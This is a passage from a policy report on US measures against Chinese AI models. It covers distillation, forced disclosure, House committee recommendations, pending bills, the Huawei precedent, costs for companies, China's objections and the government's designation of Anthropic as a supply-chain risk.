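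Distillation is hard to detect because a distiller's questions can look like anyone else's. In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, O'Brien quotes Chan, an expert who thinks American laboratories could detect it better by sharing information. A few hundred accounts may not look odd to one laboratory, but several laboratories together might recognise them as part of the same network.

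People also disagree about what was taken, and Johnson notes that the ownership of data in AI systems is contested. American developers trained their own models on books and articles whose publishers never agreed to it, and some of those publishers are suing. This makes "theft" harder to prove in court than a breach of Anthropic's terms, though it doesn't excuse fake accounts.

Distillation matters to the insurer because the government might respond with sanctions, a possibility Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised in July. It doesn't affect where the insurer's prompts go. Under the usual American financial sanctions, a US company can't pay a sanctioned company or deal in its property, so if Moonshot were sanctioned, a large host that pays it for the right to serve Kimi K3 would have to stop. Airbnb and DoorDash, which have paid no Chinese developer, would be less exposed, but they would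 still need legal advice on whether running a free copy counts as dealing in the developer's property.

### Forced disclosure

Three people told Reuters in November 2026 that administration officials had also discussed a milder measure, requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

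Disclosure would help customers such as the programmer whose employer bans Chinese models, who had no way of knowing what Composer 2 was. But a notice saying only that a company uses Qwen could be misleading, because many readers would conclude that their data goes to China. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. A useful notice would name the developer, the host and the country where the model runs.

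The government would also have to decide when a modified model no longer counts as Chinese. Thomson Reuters runs a version of Qwen inside its own infrastructure and describes it as "substantially retrained". If retraining removes the duty to disclose, companies could easily avoid it. If it doesn't, the duty could pass to any number of later owners, some of whom won't know the model's origin.

### The House committees' recommendations and pending bills

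The House committees made 12 recommendations on 20 November 2026. The strictest would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, Smalley reports. An American company running a power grid could then be subject to the ban even if it sold nothing to the government. The car insurer probably would not be, though that would depend on how Congress defined "sensitive".

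The committees want a standard for recording where a model came from, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other parts inside a product. These records would help with the main gap in the DeepSeek order, since an agency can't remove a model it doesn't know it has, but they would still depend on vendors telling the truth. The committees also want penalties for illicit distillation and more systematic testing of Chinese models.

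The committees' review drew on a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued in September. An advisory is guidance, so ignoring it breaks no law. But a customer or court might later ask why a company ignored a public warning from three agencies.

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025 to stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). The bill would prevent an agency from replacing DeepSeek with Qwen, another Chinese model. A newer bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Congress could also add restrictions to the 2027 defence bill, since it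 used earlier defence bills to restrict Huawei and DeepSeek.

### The Huawei precedent

The committees' main argument is a comparison with Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the two companies' equipment in 2012, years before Congress paid to remove it. The committees describe the same pattern with drones from the Chinese company DJI. Police forces, farmers and power companies already depended on DJI's drones by the time the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. If a restriction is coming anyway, it costs less before companies have built their products around the technology.

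The chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than phone masts, but this is also the best argument against a ban. A government can't reliably enforce a ban on models it can't trace. Most of the burden would fall on companies that label their models honestly, which would give an advantage to vendors willing to conceal a model's origin.

The committees also cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The attack is a serious warning about what criminals can do with open weights, but restricting which models American companies buy would not have stopped it. The banks needed better defences, which the committees also recommend.

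### Cost and the missing American alternative

A ban would hurt some companies much more than others. At Fireworks' US-only prices, Kimi K3 could cost the car insurer slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5, so the insurer would lose little by giving it up. Airbnb would lose far more, because its customer service relies partly on its own customised copies of Qwen.

Airbnb can't download and alter closed American models, so they don't fully replace what it has. Some American companies publish open-weight models. Reuters lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, and models from the start-ups Reflection AI and Thinking Machines. But the committees found no American open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. Their inquiry considered whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive proprietary models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the Select Committee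 on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

The chairmen therefore asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative think tank Manhattan Institute, also starts from the premise that Chinese laboratories are now the world's default source of open weights. It argues for a legal safe harbour for open models.

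Developing a good American model is the more promising part of the committees' programme. It would reduce the burden of a ban and also make one less necessary, since many companies would switch without it. But training a competitive model takes months and a great deal of money, and companies will adopt more Chinese models in the meantime.

### Beijing's objections

China's foreign ministry responded to the DeepSeek order by accusing the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". American users who run the models on their own servers have some reason to agree, because the order's published concerns about Chinese servers don't apply to them.

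Beijing's own actions weaken the complaint. ABC News reports that China proposed export restrictions on certain advanced AI models the week before the DeepSeek order became public. If China adopts them, American companies could lose access to future Qwen or Kimi models regardless of US policy. The proposal supports the committees' worry about dependence better than Huawei's history does.

Trump seems unlikely to impose a broad ban soon. He returned from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen hours before the committees published their report. His officials chose to discuss disclosure partly because it would provoke Beijing less.

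### The same kind of power against other suppliers

The first company excluded under the 2018 Act was Acronis, a Swiss cyber-security company. In 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence ordered intelligence agencies to stop buying from Acronis and to remove its products.

The government has also designated an American AI developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. On 5 March Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed that the Pentagon had made the designation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Other agencies then began to drop Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic challenged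 the designation in court.

The label was unrelated to Chinese ownership or to where Claude ran. A contractor that had replaced DeepSeek with Claude to protect its government business might have had to replace Claude a few weeks later.
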